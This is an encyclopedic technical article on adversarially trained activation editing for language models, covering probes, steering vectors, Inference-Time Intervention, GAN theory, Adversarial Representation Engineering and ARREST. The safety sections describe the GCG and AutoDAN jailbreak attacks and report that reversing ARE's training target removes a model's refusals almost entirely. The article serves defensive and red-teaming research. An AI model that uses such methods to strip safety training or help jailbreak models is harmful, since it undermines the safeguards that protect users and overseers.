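# Adversarially trained networks that move a language model's activations toward aligned ones

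## Activations, steering and adversarial training

Adversarially trained activation editing is a family of methods for correcting a large language model by changing its activations, the long vectors of numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a reply. The methods don't edit the prompt or the finished reply directly. One neural network, the generator, edits activations linked to harmful or false answers. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the edited activations from reference activations taken from a setting where the model behaves well, such as a safety-tuned version of the same model or the same model with the right answer already in its prompt. Ideally, training continues until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

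The main examples are Adversarial Representation Engineering (2024), which uses the language model itself as the generator, and *ARREST* (Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a small separate network to edit one layer and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The direct evidence is thin, with only a handful of papers on models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the results may not carry over to much larger systems.

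### Activations and probes

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, each vector has 1,600 numbers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream, and after the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation, also called a hidden state, is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, changing the stream at layer 14 changes the input to every later layer.

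To edit activations usefully, a researcher has to know which ones go with false or harmful answers. Researchers usually find this out with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained one probe for every attention head of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. (An attention block has several heads, and each computes its own short vector before adding to the stream.) Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Pairing the questions with true and false answers gave 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. They ran each pair through the model, recorded every head's activation x at the last token, and fitted a probe of the form sigmoid(θ · x), where θ is a learned direction and the sigmoid function converts θ · x into a probability.

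For many heads, the probe did no better than chance. The best one, on head 18 of layer 14, classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly. Li and colleagues reported a 40% gap between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's answers, and took this as a sign that the model often has the right information internally and fails to use it. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which only has to grade a finished answer and would score 50% by guessing, while the model has to produce the answer. Still, the information is there, which is enough reason to try editing the activations.

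### Steering vectors and the limits of a fixed shift

The simplest edit is to add the same vector, called a steering vector, every time. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate", through a model. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, scaled the difference, and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. Adding a vector built this way from the word "weddings" at the best layer made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without it.

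Inference-Time Intervention, or ITI, is the version that later work most often takes as its baseline for truthfulness. Li and colleagues ranked the attention heads by the accuracy of their probes on held-out data, kept the top K, and replaced the activation x of each of these heads with

$$x + \alpha \sigma \theta$$

The attention block then adds the shifted activation to the residual stream as usual. θ is the "truthful" direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the number of standard deviations to shift by. Heads outside the top K stay as they are. Li and colleagues searched over settings and chose K = 48 and α = 15. The method repeats the shift for every token the model generates.

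Two natural choices for θ are the direction that the probe learned and the direction from the average activation of false answers to the average activation of true ones. Li and colleagues scored both by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that replies "I have no comment" to everything scores zero. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% unedited, 31.2% with a push in a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's direction and 42.3% with the difference of averages. The direction that best tells true from false was therefore not the best one to push along. This difference between detecting a property and producing it matters later for any method that uses a classifier's output as its training signal.

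ITI raised the combined score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The abstract calls this score truthfulness, but truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. ITI also raised the average loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better, from 2.56 to 2.92 for Alpaca and from 2.63 to 3.36 for Vicuna, a sister model. When Li and colleagues gave each method 5% of the questions to work with, ITI scored 43.5% on LLaMA-7B, below the 49.5% from the obvious alternative of putting worked examples in the prompt. Using both gave 51.4%.

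ITI adds a single constant vector per layer, no matter how many heads it modifies. A user can write that vector into the model's bias terms once, after which it adds no computation. Its main weakness is also that the vector is constant. An activation that already leads to a true answer gets the same push as one that leads to a false answer, and a question about coffee gets the same push as a question about fraud. A constant shift moves the centre of a cloud of activations without changing its spread or shape. If some false answers need correcting in one direction and some in another, no single vector will correct both. Li and colleagues saw hints that this is the case. When they plotted the true and false activations of their best head, the two clouds overlapped heavily, and a second probe, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first, still did better than chance.

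An edit that replaces an activation h with a function G(h), instead of adding a constant to h, could move one activation far and leave a nearby one unchanged. A function this flexible needs a training signal, which the discriminator provides.

### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed the scheme for images. Their generator turned random noise into pictures, and their discriminator received real and generated pictures and put out, for each, the probability that it was real. Activation editing keeps this arrangement, the generative adversarial network or GAN, and changes what goes in. Source activations h take the place of the noise and reference activations take the place of the real pictures. The objective is then

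$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{h \sim p_{\mathrm{src}}}[\log(1 - D(G(h)))]$$

The first term is large when the discriminator D gives reference activations a high probability of being genuine, and the second is large when D gives edited activations a low probability. Training adjusts D to raise the sum of the two terms and adjusts G to lower it, though G affects only the second term.

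For any fixed generator it is possible to write down the best discriminator. Take a single point x, where reference activations have density p_ref(x) and edited activations have density p_gen(x). The point contributes p_ref log D + p_gen log(1 − D) to the objective, and a little calculus puts the maximum at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)}$$

Where reference activations are three times as dense as edited ones, the best discriminator outputs 3/4. Where the two densities are equal, it outputs 1/2. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with this discriminator, the objective reaches its minimum of −log 4, or about −1.39, when the densities are equal everywhere. Otherwise, it exceeds the minimum by twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical.

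As a toy case, suppose that an activation is a single number, that source activations follow a bell curve centred at −2 with variance 1, written N(−2, 1), and that reference activations follow N(2, 1). Suppose also that the generator returns its input unchanged before training. The formula then gives D*(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4x)). At 0, midway between the curves, this is 1/2. At −2, the centre of the source curve, it is about 0.0003, so the best discriminator correctly assigns almost no probability to the activation being a reference one.

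The proof assumes networks that can represent any function and a discriminator that reaches its optimum after every change to the generator. Real training meets neither condition. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated single training steps between the two networks. They warned that a generator trained too much between discriminator updates may collapse, sending many different inputs to the same output. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists collapse among the method's limitations, along with cycling during training. Collapse makes an image generator's output less varied. In an activation editor, it would send many different prompts to the same internal state, and the language model would presumably give them much the same reply.

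### Two losses for the generator

In the objective above, the generator minimises log(1 − D). Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that this works badly early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects every generated sample, and suggested minimising −log D instead. Both losses fall as D rises, but their gradients differ in size.

The losses log(1 − D) and −log D have different gradients with respect to the discriminator's logit s, the raw score that a sigmoid turns into the probability D that an activation is genuine. The slope of log(1 − D) has size D, and the slope of −log D has size 1 − D. If the discriminator gives an edited activation a 1% chance of being genuine, the first loss has a gradient of size 0.01 and the second has one of size 0.99, which is 99 times as large. The two are equal in size at D = 1/2, and above that the first is larger. Across a batch, log(1 − D) therefore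 gives most weight to edits that already pass, while −log D gives most weight to those that fail. The second seems better for correcting a model.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that the weak gradient can persist beyond the first few training steps. When two distributions lie on low-dimensional surfaces in a high-dimensional space, as those of images probably do, a perfect discriminator almost always exists, and the gradient of log(1 − D) approaches zero as a trained discriminator approaches the perfect one. In an experiment, they froze an image generator after as many as 25 passes through its data, when its pictures looked remarkably good, and trained a new discriminator against it. In some runs the discriminator reached full accuracy in fewer than 50 steps.

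Dasgupta and colleagues write ARREST's loss in the log(1 − D) form and edit the layer where a probe most accurately separates source from reference activations. In theory, this combination is the most exposed to vanishing gradients. The design may reduce the problem because the discriminator has only one layer and the generator has a further loss, which supplies a gradient whatever the discriminator outputs.

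Arjovsky and Bottou found that even with the −log D loss, updates got worse as the discriminator improved. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, describes the loss as widely used but links switching to it with more unstable and oscillating training.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaces the discriminator's probability with a critic's score, which has no upper or lower bound. Training widens the gap between the critic's average score on reference samples and its average score on generated ones. The critic could widen this gap just by multiplying all its scores, so the method requires that the scores of any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between the inputs. The largest gap possible under that limit equals the Wasserstein distance, also called the Earth-Mover distance. This is the least work needed to turn one probability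 distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

In the toy case, the Wasserstein distance between N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1) is 4, and the best critic is f(x) = x. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so a source point at −2 receives the same gradient as a point at 1. Under log(1 − D) with the best discriminator, the point at −2 would receive a gradient of only about 0.0013. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a related problem, which Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated with two parallel lines. The divergence stays at log 2 however close the lines are and drops to zero only when they coincide, while the Wasserstein distance shrinks steadily as they approach.

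The limit on the critic's steepness is hard to enforce. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight of the critic to a small range, −0.01 to 0.01, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), a range that is too small weakens the critic and can make its gradients vanish or explode. Using a critic fixes saturation, but it doesn't fix a different problem that critics share with every discriminator.

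### Transport maps and paired losses

A transport map is a function T that turns a sample h from a source distribution into a sample T(h) from a reference distribution. A generator is a transport map if its adversarial training succeeds completely. Dasgupta and colleagues describe ARREST's generator as such a map, from the misaligned distribution to the aligned one.

Usually more than one map turns the source distribution into the target. In the toy case, both T(x) = x + 4 and T(x) = −x turn N(−2, 1) into N(2, 1) exactly. The first shifts every point to the right, sending −3 to 1 and −1 to 3. The second reflects every point about zero, sending −3 to 3 and −1 to 1, so the lowest points in the source become the highest in the target. For either map, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and the Wasserstein distance is zero. More training or data would not favour one map over the other,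 because the adversarial loss depends only on the distribution of outputs, not on which input produced each one.

If each activation were a single number, there would be two smooth ways to map activations onto the aligned distribution. With thousands of numbers there can be infinitely many, because rotating a round distribution about its centre leaves it unchanged. In a language model, an activation's position within the distribution carries, among other things, what the prompt was about. An editor that matched the aligned distribution but mixed up the positions within it could give a model the internal state of a safe answer to a different question.

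One remedy is to prefer the map that moves points the least, measured by average squared distance. The slide moves every point by 4, so its average is 16, while the flip's average is 20. For bell curves, the map that moves points the least has a closed formula, so finding it doesn't require a discriminator.

Another remedy is to restrict which maps the generator can learn. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) did this in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, an early use of adversarial training to map between embedding spaces. An embedding here is a vector of 300 numbers that represents a word, learned from the Wikipedia of one language. The researchers had English and Italian vectors but no dictionary. Their generator was a single matrix, which they trained with the −log form of the loss until a discriminator had trouble telling mapped English words from Italian ones. They kept the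 matrix close to orthogonal, meaning that it could rotate or reflect the English vectors but not stretch them, so words near each other in English stayed near each other after mapping. They then used pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a makeshift dictionary and refitted the matrix to it.

The full procedure found a correct Italian translation on the first try for 66.2% of English test words, against 63.7% for a matrix fitted to a real dictionary of 5,000 words. It did worse than the matrix for languages further apart, with 32.5% against 42.7% from English to Chinese.

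An orthogonal matrix can still be a reflection, so the restriction alone does not rule out the equivalent of T(x) = −x. The method seems to have worked anyway because clouds of word vectors are lopsided, so few rotations align one closely with another. Conneau and colleagues also tried matching only the first two moments of the clouds, which describe roughly their centre and spread. This failed, which they attributed to finer structure that a discriminator can detect but the first two moments miss. The toy case uses a bell curve, which has no such structure, so it is about as unfavourable as possible. How much the ambiguity affects a real activation editor depends on the shape of the activations and has to be measured. *Revisiting Adversarial Autoencoder for Unsupervised Word Translation with Cycle Consistency* (2019) later supplemented shape matching with a second map that has to return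 each point to where it started, as in the image-translation method CycleGAN.

Editors of language models have an easier way out, because pairs cost them almost nothing. Run one prompt through a base model and through its safety-tuned sibling, and every source activation h has a known partner ĥ. For factual questions, the partner can come from the same model with the answer in its prompt. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore train ARREST's generator on the sum of two losses,

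$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert G(h) - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where the second term is a reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the edited activation and its partner, and λ sets its weight. If the partner of each x in the toy case is x + 4, the slide has a reconstruction loss of zero and the flip has an average loss of 4. The tie is broken.

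Dasgupta and colleagues observe that with λ near zero, the generator follows only the adversarial signal and may discard the content of the prompt, while a very large λ makes it copy the partner, which for a harmful request is typically a stock refusal. The best argument for using a discriminator even when pairs are available is that minimising squared error favours averages. When similar source activations have quite different partners, the generator minimises its loss by producing a point between them, which may not resemble any activation the reference model produces. A discriminator can penalise such outputs.

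## Adversarial Representation Engineering: the language model as generator

Adversarial Representation Engineering (ARE) trains the language model itself as the generator, rather than a separate editing network, so the edit ends up in the model's weights. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Towards General Conceptual Model Editing via Adversarial Representation Engineering*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2024 as *Adversarial Representation Engineering*.

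The name refers to representation engineering, a 2023 proposal by Zou and colleagues to read and control concepts such as honesty in a model's activations. To control a concept, they added a vector to the activations, much as in activation steering. Zhang and colleagues objected that such a vector can overfit the examples it comes from, depends heavily on the chosen settings and can damage the model's output. They still read concepts from activations but replaced the vector with training.

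### Target and anti-target prompts

The formal aim is simple to write down. Take a concept c, such as anger or truthfulness, and an ideal judge J_c, which returns 1 for a reply that shows the concept and 0 for one that doesn't. If M_θ(x) is the reply of a model with weights θ to a prompt x, the best weights maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[J_c(M_\theta(x))\right]$$

averaged over the prompts that users send. Nobody has a perfect judge or a full description of what users send, so Zhang and colleagues used two small sets of prompts instead. Target prompts draw out the concept reliably, and anti-target prompts draw it out less often or not at all. For anger, the anti-target prompts are neutral requests, and adding "respond in an angry manner" to each one gives the target prompts.

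For truthfulness, Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 general instructions from Alpaca's training data, split them randomly into two equal groups, and put "Please give a truthful answer" before every instruction in one group. For safety, they used an existing set of prompts already labelled normal or malicious. They estimate that about 100 prompts of each kind are enough, and a chatbot can write them.

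In the truthfulness data, the target and anti-target prompts contain different instructions, so no anti-target prompt is paired with a target prompt. The training signal therefore depends only on the overall distribution of activations in each group, and many different maps between the two distributions fit equally well.

The prompts also define the concept. "Truthful" here means the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter model prompted to be truthful, and such a model may still have learned a common misconception as fact. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on hand-written or machine-written data as one of ARE's two main limitations.

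### The discriminator and the adapters

Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt through the model and joined the hidden states of the prompt's last token at the last five layers into one vector, r, for the discriminator to classify. In Llama-2-7B each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so r has 20,480. The last token is a sensible choice because the model computes the first word of its reply from that position, and a refusal usually shows in the first few words.

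The discriminator is a two-layer network with 512 hidden units that outputs D(r), the probability that r came from a target prompt. Connecting its 20,480 inputs to the hidden units takes about 10.5 million weights, but Zhang and colleagues trained on fewer than 1,000 examples. A network of that size could separate the target examples from the others by memorising chance differences between them.

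The language model's original weights stay frozen. Training changes only a set of adapters, small additions to the weights of selected layers, which Zhang and colleagues built with a standard technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Where a layer has a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA uses

$$W + BA$$

in which B has d rows and only k columns, and A has k rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and k = 8, a typical choice, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. B usually starts at zero, so the model begins training with its behaviour unchanged. After training, the user can add BA to W once and throw the discriminator away. The edited model then runs exactly as fast as the original, but the edit acts on every prompt, including those that needed no correction.

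### One round of training

A round of the algorithm starts by running all the prompts through the current version of the model. This gives a set R_T of vectors from target prompts and a set R_A from anti-target prompts. The discriminator then trains on these labelled vectors by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\frac{1}{|R_T| + |R_A|}\left(\sum_{r \in R_T} \log D(r) + \sum_{r \in R_A} \log\left(1 - D(r)\right)\right)$$

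which is small when D gives target vectors a high probability and anti-target vectors a low one. With two sets of equal size, this is half the objective of the original GAN with its sign reversed.

Next the discriminator is frozen and the adapters train. If I is the set of all prompts of both kinds, and G_θ(x) is the vector that the model produces for prompt x, the adapters minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x \in I} \log D(G_\theta(x))$$

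The gradient passes from the discriminator's output back through the model's layers to the adapters. The next round uses new vectors from the changed model. Zhang and colleagues allow training to stop early once the discriminator can no longer separate the two sets, when its loss should be near log 2, or 0.69. They report training times of about 30 minutes for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 3 minutes for each of the two other chat models in their safety experiments.

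The adapters' loss has the −log D form, so it gives most weight to the vectors that the discriminator rates least likely to be targets. If the discriminator gives every target vector a probability of 0.9 and every anti-target vector 0.1, then L_D is 0.105 and L_G is 1.204. The gradient with respect to the discriminator's logit has size 0.9 for an anti-target prompt and 0.1 for a target prompt. Target prompts contribute because the sum in L_G runs over both kinds. Goodfellow and colleagues' scheme for images differs in this respect, because training does not change the real images.

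Neither loss is computed directly from the words of a reply. ARE has no reconstruction loss and no penalty for diverging from the original model's predictions. Only the adapters' limited size and the short training protect the model's other abilities.

### A reference that moves

Each round takes its target vectors from the edited model, so the reference can shift while the model is being trained to match it. In the toy case of single-number activations, suppose that anti-target activations follow N(−2, 1), target activations follow N(2, 1), and the adapters can only add the same amount b to every activation. Both distributions then move by b, and their means stay 4 apart. A retrained discriminator separates them as easily as before, so training against it shifts the activations again, and this can go on indefinitely. With a fixed reference, shifting the anti-target activations by 4 would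 have made the two distributions match.

To close the gap, the adapters have to change the model's response to the two kinds of prompt by different amounts. In the most extreme case, called collapse, they send every prompt to the same vector, and the discriminator can only guess. ARE's losses allow collapse, whereas a fixed reference rules it out, because the target vectors vary from prompt to prompt and a generator with a single output can't match them.

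Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that nothing so drastic happened. In their two-dimensional plots of one run, the target cloud stays roughly where it was while the other moves into it, and by their measurements the edited models' text is far less repetitive than it would be after total collapse. But this outcome was due to the training conditions rather than the objective, so a longer run or larger adapters might not produce it.

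### Why the discriminator keeps training

A simpler method would train the discriminator once, freeze it and fine-tune the model until the discriminator classifies its activations as showing the target concept. Zhang and colleagues avoid this because a classifier trained on a small dataset may rely on fragile features, patterns that happen to separate the training examples but have little to do with the concept. Many examples also lie close to its decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the classification. Fine-tuning against such a classifier can change its output while leaving the model's replies as untruthful or harmful as before.

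Retraining the discriminator makes this harder. The first discriminator may rely on some accidental feature of the target vectors. The adapters then learn to give every vector that feature, so it no longer separates the two sets, and the discriminator has to find another difference when it trains again. If this continues long enough, the differences that are easy to fake should run out, leaving the ones associated with the concept.

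Li and colleagues' work on ITI supports the worry, since pushing along the direction their probe learned worked less well than pushing along the difference of averages. There is less evidence that retraining the discriminator solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues report no run with a frozen discriminator, so their experiments show how well the whole procedure works but not how much retraining contributes. A discriminator with 10.5 million weights may also keep finding new accidental features for longer than it is practical to train.

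### Refusals under automated attack

In the safety experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of about 500 malicious prompts, and counted any response other than a refusal as a successful attack. They reported defence results for two open models from 2023, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, against two automated attacks from the same year, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a request, and AutoDAN evolves readable prompts for the same purpose.

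The paper compares ARE with two defences that change only the prompt. Self-Reminder adds a reminder to behave responsibly, and In-Context Defense adds an example of a refusal.

| Model | Defence | No attack | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 100.0% | 70.0% | 51.3% |
| | Self-Reminder | 100.0% | 85.6% | 60.2% |
| | In-Context Defense | 100.0% | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| | ARE | 100.0% | 99.0% | 89.7% |
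| Vicuna-7B | None | 95.0% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| | Self-Reminder | 99.3% | 12.3% | 12.9% |
| | In-Context Defense | 99.7% | 4.0% | 18.4% |
| | ARE | 100.0% | 44.3% | 32.3% |

ARE had the highest refusal rate under both attacks on both models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut the success rate of AutoDAN attacks from 30.0% to 1.0% and that of GCG attacks from 48.7% to 10.3%. Almost all attacks on Vicuna succeeded before the edit, and most still succeeded after it.

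The text accompanying these figures overstates how safe the edited Vicuna was. Zhang and colleagues write that attack success fell to 41.1% for AutoDAN and 28.8% for GCG, but those numbers are the sizes of the drops in percentage points (44.3 − 3.2 = 41.1 and 32.3 − 3.5 = 28.8). Attack success actually fell to 55.7% for AutoDAN and 67.7% for GCG.

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they ran the GCG search on the original model or the edited one, which affects how much protection their results show. A GCG string is fitted to one particular set of weights. If they built the attack prompts on the original model and reused them on the edited one, some attacks may have failed only because the weights had changed, and an attacker who repeated the search could do better. The figures are much stronger evidence if they ran the search again on the edited model. *AnchorRep* (2026), a later paper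 on a different defence, explicitly includes this test, with attacks by an adversary who has full access to the defended models, including Vicuna.

The table also covers only malicious prompts, so a model that refused everything would score 100% throughout. This is a concern for ARE because L_G pushes every training prompt towards the target concept, including harmless prompts when that concept is refusal. Zhang and colleagues give no refusal rate for harmless requests.

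They concluded from these results that editing might be an effective alternative or complement to standard alignment methods such as RLHF. They did not compare editing with those methods, and Llama-2-7B-Chat had already been through RLHF before they edited it, so the evidence better supports editing as a complement than as an alternative.

More recent evidence on related methods also favours direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared DPO with three ways of steering activations, using the same amount of safety data for each. It tested three models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and used a language model to judge the replies. Under a well-known role-play jailbreak, the unmodified models complied with about 41% of harmful requests on average. DPO reduced this to 2.7%,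 and the best steering method reduced it to 30.8%. The two simpler steering methods, one of them modelled on ITI, made almost no difference.

That comparison did not include ARE, which falls somewhere between the two groups because it changes weights, as DPO does, but takes its training signal from activations. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the DPO models on ordinary harmless instructions, attack success under the same jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. The same may happen with ARE, since later tuning can also overwrite its weight edits, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

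### Truthful answers

Zhang and colleagues tested truthfulness with the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. They gave the model each question with all its options in random order, about five on average, and checked whether it picked the single correct one. Random guessing would score 22.6%. The training data contained only general instructions, so the test measured whether the edit carried over to a different kind of question.

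Llama2-7B answered 30.35% of the questions correctly before the edit and 52.14% after it. Mistral-7B, an open model from Mistral AI, rose from 40.51% to 60.10%. ITI reached 36.84% and 45.17% on the same two models. These scores aren't comparable with Li and colleagues' ITI scores, which came from grading free-form answers. Zhang and colleagues also don't say how they set ITI's strength or how many attention heads they edited, and both choices affect its results. Still, ARE's lead of about 15 points on each model is large compared with the standard error, which is less than 2 points for a score near 50% on 817 questions.

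More surprisingly, ARE outperformed the prompt that supplied its target. When Zhang and colleagues put a request for a truthful answer before the test questions and left the weights alone, Llama2-7B scored 34.27% and Mistral-7B scored 46.02%. If ARE had only taught the models to behave as though someone had made that request, they should have scored about the same, but they scored 18 and 14 points higher. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is effective and don't explain it.

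One possible explanation is that the reference moves during training. L_G pushes the target vectors further in whatever direction the discriminator associates with truthfulness, so over several rounds both sets of vectors can end up well beyond where the target began. Training would then have gone further than the prompt could in the direction the prompt supplied.

Some of the gain could instead come from the model answering in the expected format more often. A model that rambles or names no option gets no credit, however much it knows, and Llama2-7B's starting score was only 8 points above chance. A count of replies that named no option, before and after the edit, would help separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not publish one.

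### How reliable the figures are

In the required NeurIPS checklist, Zhang and colleagues stated that their figures came from repeated experiments with little variation, but their account of the experiments includes neither the number of runs nor error bars. The TruthfulQA scores appear to come from single runs. Of the twelve percentages reported for the two models, eleven correspond exactly to a whole number of questions out of 817 (52.14% is 426 questions, for example), and the twelfth is off by a hundredth of a point. An average over several runs would usually fall between whole numbers, unless every run gave identical answers.

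The evidence for larger models is weaker still. An appendix table covers Llama-2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters and a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, but its six numbers are identical to six in the main table for the 7-billion-parameter models, and three of them appear under the name of a different baseline method. A copying mistake seems the most likely explanation. Without a corrected table, the results provide no evidence about models above 7 billion parameters.

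Zhang and colleagues released their code, so an outside check would not be difficult, but nobody appears to have published one. The results are best read as what one group obtained in 2024 with small open models from 2023.

### Reversible targets

ARE does not specify which behaviour is good. In its formal setup every concept has a negation, for which the ideal judge returns 1 − J_c, and the algorithm can train towards either. When Zhang and colleagues made untruthfulness the target, Llama2-7B's TruthfulQA score fell to 11.75% and Mistral-7B's to 22.03%. Mistral's score is what guessing would give. Llama's is about half that, which is possible only if the model still has some information about which answers are right and avoids them. Prompting the unedited models for untruthful answers lowered their scores only to 25.95% and 40.26%, respectively.

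Zhang and colleagues report that reversing the target in the safety experiments removed refusals almost completely on every model they tried. They present this as a tool for red-teaming, in which developers attack their own models to find weaknesses. In their appendix, they name misuse as the other main limitation and call for research on preventive measures, but they don't propose any. They cite the method's defensive use in their answer to the NeurIPS checklist question about safeguards for release.

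*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that ARE can either reinforce alignment or remove it, and Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for ARREST. The danger mainly concerns models whose weights are public, because the training needs access to them. Ordinary fine-tuning could already remove refusals from such models in 2023, but ARE does so more effectively. ARE is also limited as a defence, because if a developer strengthens a model with it and then publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can train the model in the opposite direction.

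## ARREST: a separate network that edits one layer

ARREST (Adversarial Resilient Regulation Enhancing Safety and Truth) uses a separate generator to replace the activation at one layer while the language model replies. Dasgupta and colleagues presented the method in March 2026 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics.

The reference activations come from a frozen model, so unlike ARE's, they don't change during training. For harmful requests, the frozen model is a safety-tuned version; for factual questions, it is the model shown the right answer. Dasgupta and colleagues used five open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. For each one, they recorded source and reference activations, trained a probe on every layer, and picked the layer where the probe best separated the two sets. They then trained a generator against a discriminator at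 that layer and inserted the generator into the model.

### Misalignment as a measured difference

The idea behind the method is that false answers and unsafe answers have a common cause, which Dasgupta and colleagues call "representational misalignment". They define it as a difference between the distribution of the base model's activations and the distribution of the reference activations at the same layer. For a single activation h with reference partner ĥ, they write the drift as

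$$\Delta h = \delta(h, \hat{h})$$

where δ is a measure of distance that they don't specify. They stress that the term is operational and makes no claim about what the model means or believes. An earlier account of the method, a master's thesis by Dasgupta (2025), in *From Vigilance to Veracity*, used the more ambitious name "concept misalignment" for the same thing.

An operational definition lets a researcher measure misalignment without deciding what a truthful or harmless activation looks like, but it counts every difference as misalignment, including those unrelated to truth or safety. A chat model differs from its base model in tone, format and length of reply as well as in its willingness to help with a crime. A prompt that contains the answer also differs in length and wording from one that doesn't.

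The definition also makes the claim of a common cause weaker than it sounds. In the factual setting, the same weights produce both the source and reference activations. If adding the answer to the prompt changes the reply, some activations must have changed, because the model computes its reply from them. Finding a difference in activations is therefore no evidence that hallucination and unsafe compliance share a mechanism. The claim that changing the activations at a single layer is enough to correct the reply is more substantial, and the experiments test it. Whether one correction works for both problems remains untested, because Dasgupta and colleagues used the same training method to produce separate generators for facts and for safety.

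### An edit before the residual stream

ARREST edits activations at the same site as ITI, inside the attention block. The block joins the short vectors from its heads, multiplies the result by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the product to the residual stream. ARREST reads and replaces the joined vector before the multiplication. If z is the residual stream before the block, h is the joined vector and W is the output projection, the usual update and the edited one are

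$$z + Wh \qquad \text{and} \qquad z + W\,G(h)$$

The edit therefore changes what one block adds to the stream, but not what was already there. Llama-2-7B, for example, has 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block that write to the stream, and ARREST replaces the contribution of one of these 64 blocks.

This limits the damage a bad generator can do. Even if G returned the same vector for every prompt, z would still contain what the earlier layers had computed about the prompt, and later attention blocks could bring in information from its tokens. The site also limits how much a good generator can correct. If the earlier layers have put a false answer in z, the generator can only add something that outweighs it or leads later layers to a different answer.

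The notation obscures this point, because Dasgupta and colleagues use h for the hidden state in general and specify the site only in their implementation details. The thesis is clearer, because Dasgupta writes out the attention update and gives each head's output its own symbol. The number of trained parameters, about 33 million according to Dasgupta and colleagues, suggests that the generator edits all the heads together rather than one at a time. A head in Llama-2-7B outputs 128 numbers, so a two-layer network for a single head would need only about 33 thousand weights, and 32 such networks would need about a million.

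During training, ARREST records activations only "at the first generated token", which gives one source vector and one reference vector per prompt. This choice fits other researchers' finding, cited in the paper, that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. However, the generator learns nothing from activations later in the reply.

### Choosing the layer

To choose a layer, Dasgupta and colleagues trained an independent probe on each one to separate source from reference activations. They define the drift at layer ℓ as the distance between the probe's outputs for the two kinds of activation, and select the layer with the largest drift:

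$$D(\ell) = \delta\left(P(h_\ell), P(\hat{h}_\ell)\right), \qquad \ell^* = \arg\max_\ell D(\ell)$$

P is the probe, and D(ℓ) is a drift score, unrelated to the discriminator. In practice, ARREST used the layer with the highest probe accuracy for each benchmark, typically in the middle or later part of the model.

Dasgupta and colleagues interpret this layer as the place where misalignment is deepest, but probe accuracy only shows where the two sets are easiest to tell apart. The difference may have begun several layers earlier and accumulated in the residual stream, so that much of it is already present before the edit to one attention block's output. In ITI, the direction the probes learned was not the best one to push along, and the layer where probes are most accurate could likewise not be the best one to edit. Dasgupta and colleagues claim that editing the layer with the largest drift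 improves behaviour most reliably, but their ablation only varies how many of the top-ranked layers to edit. Testing the claim would require editing each layer alone and comparing the results.

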